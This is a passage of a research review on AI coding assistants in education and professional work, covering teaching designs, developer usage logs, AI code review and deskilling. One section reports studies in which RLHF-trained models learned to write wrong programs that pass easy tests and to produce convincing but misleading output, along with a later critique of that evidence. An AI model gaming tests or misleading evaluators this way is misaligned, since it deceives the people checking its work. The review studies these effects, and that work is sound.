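### Hints and questions

Most AI teaching assistants in programming courses are less strict than Balepur and colleagues' chatbot. They look at the student's work and give hints but not a full solution. In the common "Socratic" design, the assistant guides students only by asking questions.

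The best comparison of Socratic and more direct hints so far comes from Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*. They gave 132 students in an introductory Python course one function to write and two to debug. Two of the four assistants they tested asked questions, and the other two gave brief explanations. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code, while the other could see only the conversation. None gave complete solutions, so the trial can't show whether either style is better than giving students the code.

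Almost everyone solved all three problems. Afterwards, the students had to identify the fault in one of the debugging tasks again and explain their repair. Of those given direct hints, 64% gave a complete explanation, compared with 49% of those given Socratic questions. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of questions to 32 points in favour of direct hints. The result gives no support to the idea that questions teach more than direct hints, though the interval is too wide to show that they teach less. Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners who get only questions will struggle.

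Students were least satisfied with the Socratic assistant that could see their code, rating it 3.5 out of 5 for helping them complete the tasks. The other three versions scored between 4.1 and 4.3. It seems odd that students found the Socratic assistant less helpful when it could see their code. Perhaps people tolerate questions from an assistant that needs the answers, but resent them from one that can see the fault and won't point it out. If so, this would be a problem for any Socratic coding assistant, since the coding assistants developers use can normally see the code.

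Seven of the 30 students with that unpopular version (23%) admitted to using another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the 20 students across all groups who used another chatbot, 17 said that the assigned assistant's guidance was inadequate, and four said that it went in circles. These figures may understate the problem, because Eastwood and colleagues left out students who never used the assigned assistant or didn't finish the study, so anyone who gave up on it immediately wouldn't be counted.

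In *Pacing for Mastery* (2026), Tran, Gao and colleagues gave students in introductory computing courses a fast, medium or slow assistant. Only the slow one, which used Socratic questions, significantly increased learning. Students with less prior knowledge benefited most, which contradicts the simple rule that beginners need direct answers. The fast assistant initially helped more advanced students, but they forgot enough to lose the advantage. Few studies have measured retention. Eastwood and colleagues, for example, asked for an explanation immediately after the tasks, so they might have missed a benefit that appeared later. *Pacing for Mastery* doesn't show that the questions caused the gain, because the slow assistant differed from the others in pace as well as style, and extra time with a problem could have helped by itself.

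#### Rationing help

Another possibility is to limit how much help students get. Azimi did this for seven weeks in a master's course on data analysis. Of 33 students, 16 had an AI coach that explained the existing code and gave increasingly specific hints, but wrote no code. They could ask for 25 hints and use the coach for 15 minutes per session, and had to write a short reflection at the end. The other 17 could use any AI tool however they liked.

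The two groups did equally well on their assignments and improved by similar amounts on a test of concepts. The study had so few students that Azimi didn't attempt statistical tests, and a moderate benefit or loss could have gone unnoticed. The coach raised students' confidence in their own competence, but this may not be a benefit, because an auditor who feels more confident without being more skilled may check code less carefully.

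Rationing also failed to make students plan. Some spent most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones, while others finished with most of their hints unused. Students in both groups who had made their own rules, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it, got better results than the rest, though they may have been better students to begin with. Still, some of the coached students said they had begun to ask themselves, when using ordinary AI at home, whether a question was worth a hint. This habit could outlast the assistant, but Azimi didn't measure whether it improved anyone's skills.

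In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026) got high-school students to ask a chatbot for finished work less often and to use it more productively, but the students' exam grades didn't improve significantly. Valle Torre and colleagues suspect that changing how students ask for help isn't enough when they lack basic knowledge.

*How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* (Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues) reports a more hopeful result, but one that is hard to interpret. Its assistant, LeetCoach, refused to give full solutions and asked students how they would approach each step. Nineteen students solved three problems on the same topic, using LeetCoach only for the second. The nine novices did substantially better on the last problem than on the first. But the study had no comparison group, so they might have improved just as much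 by practising without LeetCoach or with an assistant that gave them the answer.

Scrambled code may be a better compromise between hints and solutions. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe a trial of CodeTailor, which answers requests for help by giving students the lines of a solution in the wrong order. Students learned more from it than from receiving the solution directly. They have every line they need, so they can't get stuck for lack of knowledge, but they have to work out how the lines fit together. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' own first study, however, a similar puzzle took longer than any other technique. It also annoyed some students by accepting only one order when several would have worked.

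### Learning, time and acceptance

The main comparisons are easier to judge side by side. Each row compares a teaching design with the alternative in the same trial.

| Teaching design | Alternative | Learning | Time | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation gate (Sankaranarayanan) | Same AI, no gate | 62% repaired their program alone, against 23% | 34% longer | 72% found it annoying at first |
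| Lead-and-Reveal (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | Code with an explanation | No significant gain in either study | 53% and 82% longer | Many liked the guidance, some found it slow or inflexible |
| Short snippets (Balepur and colleagues) | Agent | Better code comprehension, no clear difference in extending the program | Longer | Students preferred the agent |
| Socratic questions (Eastwood and colleagues) | Direct hints | 49% explained a repair fully, against 64% (may be chance) | About twice the messages when the assistant couldn't see the code | Lower ratings when it could |
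| Rationed hints (Azimi) | Any AI tool | No difference seen | AI use limited to 15 minutes a session | Complaints about the limit, but higher confidence |

The explanation gate has the best record on learning and is also one of the less time-consuming designs. Its users took a third longer than people with unrestricted AI, but only about three quarters as long as people who coded by hand. Unlike withholding, it also gives the user the complete code. Someone who can't solve the problem can still study the solution, as cognitive load theory recommends for beginners, and the gate's question gives them a reason to do so.

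The gate's advantage over the other designs is uncertain, though, because no trial compared them directly. Sankaranarayanan chose a question that suited the test and compared the gate with AI that explained nothing unless asked. Kazemitabaar and colleagues set a harder test, compared their techniques with code that came with an explanation, and found no reliable benefit. If an explanation beside the code gives people most of the gate's benefit, the gate isn't worth two minutes of annoyance each time. A useful next trial would give everyone the same finished code, either alone or with an explanation, a short delay or a question, and test them a month later on several faults that the question hadn't covered.

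The case for withholding answers and Socratic questioning is weaker. Both can make help harder to get, and Balepur and colleagues found that the extra comprehension brought little practical benefit within the hour. Students also tried to break the restrictions or opened another chatbot. In the Turkish classrooms, the GPT-4 tutor that gave hints avoided the harm caused by unrestricted answers, but students there couldn't switch to another chatbot.

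The gate would need a different form for today's agents. In the trial, inserting two lines could trigger it, which was tolerable because people built a small program one feature at a time. An agent may change dozens of files before the user looks at any, and nobody will explain them all. The assistant would have to choose one or two points where a misunderstanding would cause serious problems, such as what the page shows when the server rejects an enrolment, and ask about those before the change is merged. A user could also get another AI to write the answer, so the gate would work only for people who accept its purpose or whose employer checks that they understand.

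## What working developers and students do with coding assistants

In ordinary work, people mostly decide for themselves how much to hand over to an assistant and how much of the result to read, unlike participants in the experiments, who were given a task, an assistant and a time limit. Session logs show that developers increasingly let agents write all the code, although they correct the agents constantly. Surveys and interviews show what developers believe about their own skills, which may not match what they can do.

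### Who writes the code

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, analysed almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public codebases. The developers had installed a tool that saves every prompt and every action the agent takes. It also records whether a person or the agent wrote each line of the committed code, meaning the code that developers saved to the project. The agent's share was usually all or nothing:

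| | Person wrote all the committed code | Both contributed | Agent wrote at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Share of the agent's code that developers kept | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Possible security faults introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Sessions in the last column, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to more than half in the latest months of the data. Current practice is therefore closer to Balepur and colleagues' trial with an agent than to Shen and Tamkin's trial with a chat assistant.

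Developers kept more of the agent's code when they wrote none themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better in those sessions, or the developers may have looked at it less.

An automatic security scanner found over three times as many risky patterns per line in vibe-coded work as in code that a person and an agent wrote together, though some of these patterns may be harmless. Perhaps people who help write the code catch more of the agent's mistakes. But developers who leave all the coding to an agent may also have less experience, or may build the kinds of program that are hardest to secure.

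In Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after about half of their prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

But pushback includes telling the agent that something failed. A user can complain that a course disappears after a reload without reading any of the enrolment function. So the logs show that people notice when a program doesn't do what they want, but an auditor must also be able to explain why.

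These developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions. They may be keener on agents than most developers, and perhaps more careful because strangers could read what they typed.

### What people ask for

In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code or behaviour (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, so roughly two per session, on average, were requests for help understanding existing code or behaviour.

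People who ask those questions may not be trying to learn. Someone who asks which file handles enrolment may only want to tell the agent where to make a change. A language model classified each prompt without seeing the rest of the conversation, so it could hardly have told the two purposes apart.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main purpose. In 14% of sessions, the main purpose was planning a change or exploring how a system works. In 56%, it was writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents. Understanding the code seems to be a step in many sessions but rarely the main goal.

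Neither study has a category for learning. Counting the people who switch on an assistant's learning mode and leave it on would measure demand for teaching more directly, because those users have asked for it.

Anthropic also used a model to list the decisions in each session and judge who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In the enrolment example, the user would decide that a course should appear in the schedule immediately, and the agent would decide where the `await` goes. Either could decide what the page should do when the server refuses. A user who doesn't know that servers refuse requests won't raise the question, so the agent will decide.

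The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. That is good for anyone who wants working software, but if Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn from running into errors, agents are removing some of the most useful practice. The share could have fallen without each developer fixing fewer bugs, because people were using Claude Code for more kinds of work by the end.

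Users of other tools also hand over some of the thinking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. They also passed work such as understanding and validating code to the agent. This is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. It can be sensible, since a developer who asks an agent to trace a function through forty files may save an hour and still understand the answer. But it endangers auditing when the agent both writes and judges the code, and the developer reads neither the code nor the agent's reasons.

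### What they read before accepting it

Session logs record clicks and prompts but not whether anyone read what was on the screen, so Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines. Their experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. With no time limit, each used an agent called Cline to write a script that searched a folder of Excel files and copied data into a new one.

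The engineers paid most attention at the beginning. Three of the four carefully read the conversation and the agent's plan. Once the agent started work, text quickly filled the screen and two of them looked away. At the end, they checked the Excel file much more than the code. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions, but everyone stopped once the file looked right.

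They then answered questions without access to the code. None knew how many functions the script contained. More importantly, only two could explain what the first function did, minutes after accepting it.

Four people are too few to show how common this is. The researchers supplied the task and the prompt, so the engineers had little reason to care about a script they would never use again. People working on their own projects, like those in Baumann and colleagues' data, may be more demanding. Still, the observation agrees with Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which most agent users accepted changes in bulk and were worse than chatbot users at explaining the purpose of parts of their code.

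The greater interest in plans also appears in Anthropic's usage data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, such as running a command. A plan is short, and the user usually has an opinion about it. An assistant could therefore ask one useful question while the user is still looking at the plan. At that stage, asking what happens if the server refuses a request could also change the code.

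Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions. Experienced users were more willing to let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have learned which moments deserve attention, though the analysis doesn't establish that they chose the right ones.

#### Half review carefully, and half approve code they don't understand

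For review of the code itself, the best recent figures come from a survey. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half used agents every day, and almost two thirds lived in the United States. Of these users:

- 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote
- 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long
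- 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code
- 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs

The first two answers are compatible, since a developer can read every line of a change and still not understand it. Respondents said the most tiring part of supervising agents was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, and 59% rated it very or extremely demanding. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and the missing `await` is that kind of problem.

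When reviewing, 63% compared the result with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% tried to understand the approach. Only 12% used another AI tool. The vendor-sponsored survey's figure was 47%, but it measured organizations, which can run an automatic reviewer that their developers don't count as part of their own checking.

Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work (a correlation of 0.24), or who felt pressure to keep up with others (0.21), agreed more strongly that they approved code without understanding it. Both links are weak and could run in either direction. But if lack of time is the main reason, better explanations from assistants won't help much unless employers also allow time to read them.

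People tend to describe their own work as more careful than it is, so the true share who review code carefully is probably below 52%. The 50% who admitted approving code they didn't understand had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Wu and colleagues also had trouble finding genuine respondents. People could get $6 for a submission, and 380 of the 583 submissions were discarded, mostly because they had been completed suspiciously fast. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:". The remaining responses are more likely to be genuine, but they don't represent developers in general.

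Before agents, programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions, according to a study that Wu and colleagues cite. Those suggestions were mostly a few lines long and appeared where the programmer was typing. An agent's changes arrive all at once and can cover many files, so a developer who spends the same fraction of time checking them will understand a smaller share of them.

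### Students' grades and professionals' success

In an early study, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education and Student Learning Outcomes* (2024), Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič followed 32 undergraduates through ten weeks of learning React. Students who relied more on AI to generate and debug code tended to get lower final grades. The link was weaker for those who used it for explanations.

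This correlation fits the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's recordings and has the same weakness, because students who are already struggling have more reason to ask for finished code. Copying that code can also make them struggle more over the ten weeks, since a student who copies the third exercise will find the fourth harder, and the correlation can't separate these two effects.

Among professionals, the people who delegate most may be the most skilled. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task from the session transcript. The agent typically took about five actions in response to a novice's prompt, compared with twelve for an expert's. Comparing heavy and light users therefore wouldn't show how AI affects skill. It could make AI look harmful in a classroom, where struggling students rely on it, and beneficial in a company, where experts get the most out of it.

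Experts' sessions also went better. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, 15% of novices' sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

These numbers seem to support the view that people need to understand what they are supervising. However, Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so someone could look more expert just because their session was going well. Expertise also meant knowing the subject of the task, which didn't have to involve programming. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without ever having used Python.

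In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This surprisingly small difference challenges the view that users need to understand code, and it fits the earlier objection that people should audit what a program does rather than read its code.

But Anthropic's measure of success is lenient by an auditor's standards. A model must judge the session successful, and there must be at least one solid sign of success, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. An enrolment page without its `await` could meet all of these criteria on a fast connection. The comparison shows that people outside software can get agents to produce programs they're happy with, but not whether those programs contain more hidden faults. Anthropic had no information about what happened to the code after the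 session.

### What developers believe about their skills

Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff is often cited for the claim that engineers fear losing their skills. Its 132 survey responses can't show how many do, because the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, has no question about it. After the respondent's name, the questions cover how often people use Claude for various tasks and how this affects their time and output.

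In August 2025, the surveyed engineers used Claude in 59% of their work on average. Of these engineers, 55% used it daily for debugging and 42% used it daily to understand code. When asked to "estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude", more than half chose the lowest option, 0 to 20%. Models have improved greatly since then, so that answer is now mainly of historical interest.

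The worries about losing skills come from the 53 interviews, and Anthropic doesn't say how many people shared them. One engineer convincingly explained how the loss might happen. Someone hunting a difficult bug alone reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses that learning. This is close to Shen and Tamkin's explanation for their result.

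Other engineers thought they were learning faster because they could try more ideas. Some server and database specialists were building user interfaces they wouldn't have attempted before. Both accounts can be true, since a person may gain a working knowledge of many areas while losing depth in one. For auditing, a little knowledge of interfaces doesn't make up for losing the ability to trace a failure through the server.

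Junior staff at Anthropic were also asking their senior colleagues fewer questions. One senior engineer found this sad, but thought that juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Nobody tested the juniors to check this. If the engineer is right, Claude is already doing some teaching at work, at the request of people who want to learn.

The large survey at BNY Mellon also did not measure skill. Chen and colleagues reported two questions to represent nearly 3,000 developers. One asked for a satisfaction rating of Copilot, and the other asked, "On average, how much time is saved with GitHub Copilot per week?" The concerns about expertise come from 11 interviews. One manager said that a newcomer will simply accept code that works. A mid-career developer said that having to read "tons and tons of stack traces" (the reports a program produces when it crashes) had helped later.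 Another manager suspected that some programming skills would decline as handwriting has.

At both companies, much of this testimony is about people more junior than the speaker. Only three of the 11 people interviewed at the bank were early in their careers. Senior developers are well placed to notice weak code from juniors, but they are comparing today's juniors with their memories of learning to program. They also can't tell how much of the difference comes from AI.

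Trust is separate from skill, and distrust can be useful. In a short survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026), lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI. Among weekly users, 47% named it, compared with 38% of daily users. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. Developers who look things up elsewhere may catch a misleading explanation. Daily users may distrust AI less because they have learned when it is reliable, because they have stopped checking, or because people who already trusted AI use it more.

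Some developers already choose to do some of their work without an assistant. One Anthropic engineer occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could easily have done it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The survey combined those two motives, so the share who practise deliberately is unknown. Even so, the figure weakens the case for making assistants withhold code from professionals, since many of them can decide for themselves when to work without one. Beginners are less able to make that decision because they may not know which parts of the work would teach them something.

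To decide when to practise, people also have to notice that a skill is fading, and they are unreliable judges of how AI affects them. Wu and colleagues cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with it. Participants in the learning experiments also sometimes misjudged its effect, even though they were assessing a session that had just ended. A gradual loss over two years would be harder to notice, because developers discover that they can no longer trace a failed request only when they have to do it alone, which happens less often when they use agents.

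## Whether understanding helps people catch faults, and whether the skill fades

The case for teaching people to understand code, and for keeping experienced developers in practice, assumes that understanding helps people find faults and that developers get worse without practice. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed, and the best evidence on the second comes from doctors.

### Who finds the faults

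Before AI, some companies had engineers inspect code line by line. On one IBM system, inspectors found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests (automatic checks on small parts of a program) found 8, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). The paper also reports a conclusion that favours teaching. Porter and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review uncovered, and that changing the review procedure made almost no difference.

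Expertise could mean general skill or familiarity with a particular program. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) describes research in which reviewers with more coding experience wrote more useful comments, but having written or reviewed the same file before had no significant association with usefulness. Developers on Mozilla's core project, however, blamed superficial reviews on unfamiliarity with the codebase. If the first result is right, an assistant should focus on teaching ideas that carry over to other programs, such as what can go wrong during a slow request. But a useful comment may be about a confusing name, so the research on usefulness isn't direct evidence about catching faults.

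Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, directly measured how well people find faults. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs. The problems ranged from duplicated code to a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The programs were reviewed by 29 people, all but one of them working developers. In the median review without AI help, the reviewer found half of the planted problems.

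Years of programming experience didn't predict who found them. The coefficient for each extra year was −0.017, with a standard error of 0.022, so a rough 95% interval for the effect of ten extra years on the odds of finding a problem is:

exp(10 × (−0.017 ± 1.96 × 0.022)) ≈ 0.55 to 1.30

Ten more years of experience might therefore cut the odds by almost half or raise them by about a third, but a large benefit is unlikely. This conflicts with Porter and colleagues less than it seems to, because everyone in the experiment had programmed for at least three years, and Tufano and colleagues had chosen programs that any experienced developer could easily understand. Experience might matter much more in a payment system with a million lines of code. Years are also a crude measure of skill, so an employer who wants good auditors should test candidates on planted faults rather than pick the most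 senior.

Competent developers missed half of the problems in programs of at most about 500 lines, so understanding a program doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice its faults. The strongest experimental evidence that understanding helps is the higher repair rate after the explanation gate, but the people in that experiment already knew that their program was broken.

### Reviewing with an AI reviewer's list

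Tufano and colleagues also had developers start from a review by GPT-4, which pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average. A developer who kept those and found half of the rest would have ended up with about 70%, but the median was again 50%. The AI review seems to have replaced part of the developers' own search.

One reason is that developers who started with GPT-4's review focused on the code it had flagged. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who started without a review. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and reported more issues overall (11.8 per review, against 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor. They were no more confident in their reviews, and they saved no time.

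GPT-4 was a poor reviewer by today's standards. To imitate a much better one, Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review that listed every planted problem and told them an AI had written it. These developers kept nearly every comment, so they usually reported all the planted problems. Better AI reviewers can therefore raise the number of faults caught far more than any plausible amount of human training. However, because the review was complete and every comment in it was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether developers would have rejected a false alarm or found a planted problem that the review had missed.

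*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI review agents, still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. The experiment's numbers may not hold for current models, but developers' attention might narrow further as AI reviewers improve, because developers have less reason to look beyond a list that is nearly always complete.

At work, developers are much choosier about AI comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that they adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Keeping a comment in an experimental review takes no effort, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing the code. Developers also ignore correct but trivial advice, so the suggestions they didn't adopt weren't necessarily false alarms. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and passed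 on knowledge, while over 95% of the AI's comments concerned improvements or defects. A team that leaves reviewing to AI may therefore lose some teaching it wasn't aware of.

AI reviewers also read things that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI reviews of published papers. One said that the AI had found an error in the raw code that, if real, undermined the paper's core data, and that a human reviewer would never have opened that code. Another scientist used Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's claim. The human reviewers of these papers may have understood code well, but they didn't look at it.

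Telling people that an AI wrote code makes them look at it longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the same passage when it had the label, although their eye movements suggested that they read it no more closely. The researchers had planted faults for realism but didn't count how many people found them. An earlier study that they cite linked looking longer at faulty code to finding more bugs, so the extra time may help a little.

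### Can a good explanation replace understanding?

Auditors wouldn't need to understand code if a plain-language explanation let anyone spot a fault. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with ten marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI wrote and ran programs to analyse sales data, and the participants saw only an explanation of what it had done. Virk and Liu checked each explanation by hand to make sure it was faithful and complete. They warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three best performers.

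No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and each of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Participants also raised false alarms. For example, one advised using more data to test a model than to train it.

In a second survey, eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when the explanation set out the AI's method in numbered steps. Only four of nine noticed it when the explanation also listed two technical alternatives to each step, though alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. To help an auditor, an assistant should probably describe what it did in short steps and leave out the alternatives.

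Virk and Liu had no comparison group of programmers, so their study can't show how much technical knowledge would have helped. But many of the flaws that participants missed could be caught without technical knowledge. Anybody in marketing knows that holidays affect sales, yet most participants didn't object when the AI ignored holidays. They probably had the knowledge they needed but struggled to connect it with an unfamiliar method.

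#### Models that learned to look right

Virk and Liu's explanations were honest, but an assistant's own might not be, especially if its training rewarded whatever people approved of. Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

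In the programming experiment, ten students with Python experience had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written was right, and could write and run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from the model before its extra training, and 47.9% of those from the model afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The rise wasn't due to less effort, since they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

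Wen and colleagues had trained the model with an automatic stand-in for human approval. They had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. It learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the model had learned to pass tests of that kind.

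Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind it. In a companion experiment, where models answered questions about long stories, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

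The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training or test new people on the programs, so that result is neither confirmed nor refuted, and the effect is probably exaggerated. Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off in another setting, where RLHF greatly increased the share of answers with a perfect rating but also made unverified claims and other misleading language more common.

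None of this shows that the explanations in current coding assistants mislead auditors. The students in Wen and colleagues' study judged programs without explanations, and the result of the experiment that did include arguments did not hold up. The evidence does suggest being careful with user ratings, because users rate satisfying explanations highly, and a wrong explanation of the enrolment function can be very satisfying. A company that wants explanations to help auditors should check whether people who read them reject more wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones.

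The students' mistakes also suggest what kind of understanding is worth having. Two or three easy tests were no longer enough. An auditor who thinks to test what happens when the server refuses an enrolment has a better chance of catching faults, because that test depends on knowing how such systems fail, not on how clear the code looks.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the date of each colonoscopy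 determined whether the system was on.

The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This is a large loss for three months, and AI may not be the whole explanation. The study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate even if nobody's skill had changed.

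The results with AI make this more plausible. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the original 28.4%. Pooled randomized trials suggest that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so the assisted rate should have risen if the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors' own detection had fallen so far that AI only partly made up for it. Both explanations fit the numbers, and chance could also explain the gap between 25.3% and 28.4%. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more worrying, hardly changed.

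*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. A larger Norwegian trial has since tested for a loss of skill and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

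| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the adjusted figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap and the trials counted different things, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance about the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

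Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Any loss could have faded during the first few dozen unassisted procedures, too quickly to show up in the average. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them even when it was on.

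Doctors may also learn from such a system. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies. They used existing records from only six doctors, so this is weak evidence at most.

If the loss is temporary, a programmer could recover the skill by working by hand for a month. But an organization whose automatic reviewer suddenly failed would need its auditors to check code before they had time to recover.

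### Too little practice, or too little attention

If the fall in detection in the Polish study was real, a better explanation than fading skill is that the doctors had become used to AI's help and paid less attention on days without it. People tend to describe the result as skill fading from disuse, but the doctors still did 648 procedures without AI in the second period, about a fifth fewer than the 795 in the first. That drop in practice seems too small for such experienced doctors to lose so much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect reduced attention, and mention that doctors in another experiment moved their eyes less when they used AI.

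Pilots seem to have a similar problem. The World Economic Forum's article cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation hadn't flagged, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55%, even though the information that would have revealed the mistake was in front of them. The pilots failed to check, which doesn't prove that they had forgotten how to fly. More manual flying wouldn't necessarily fix this, just as more coding by hand might not help a developer who approves a change because all the tests pass.

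People do forget skills when they stop practising for long enough. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to what may happen to a developer whose agent does all the coding, though a decade is a long time and routine accounting tasks differ from the judgement needed to check code.

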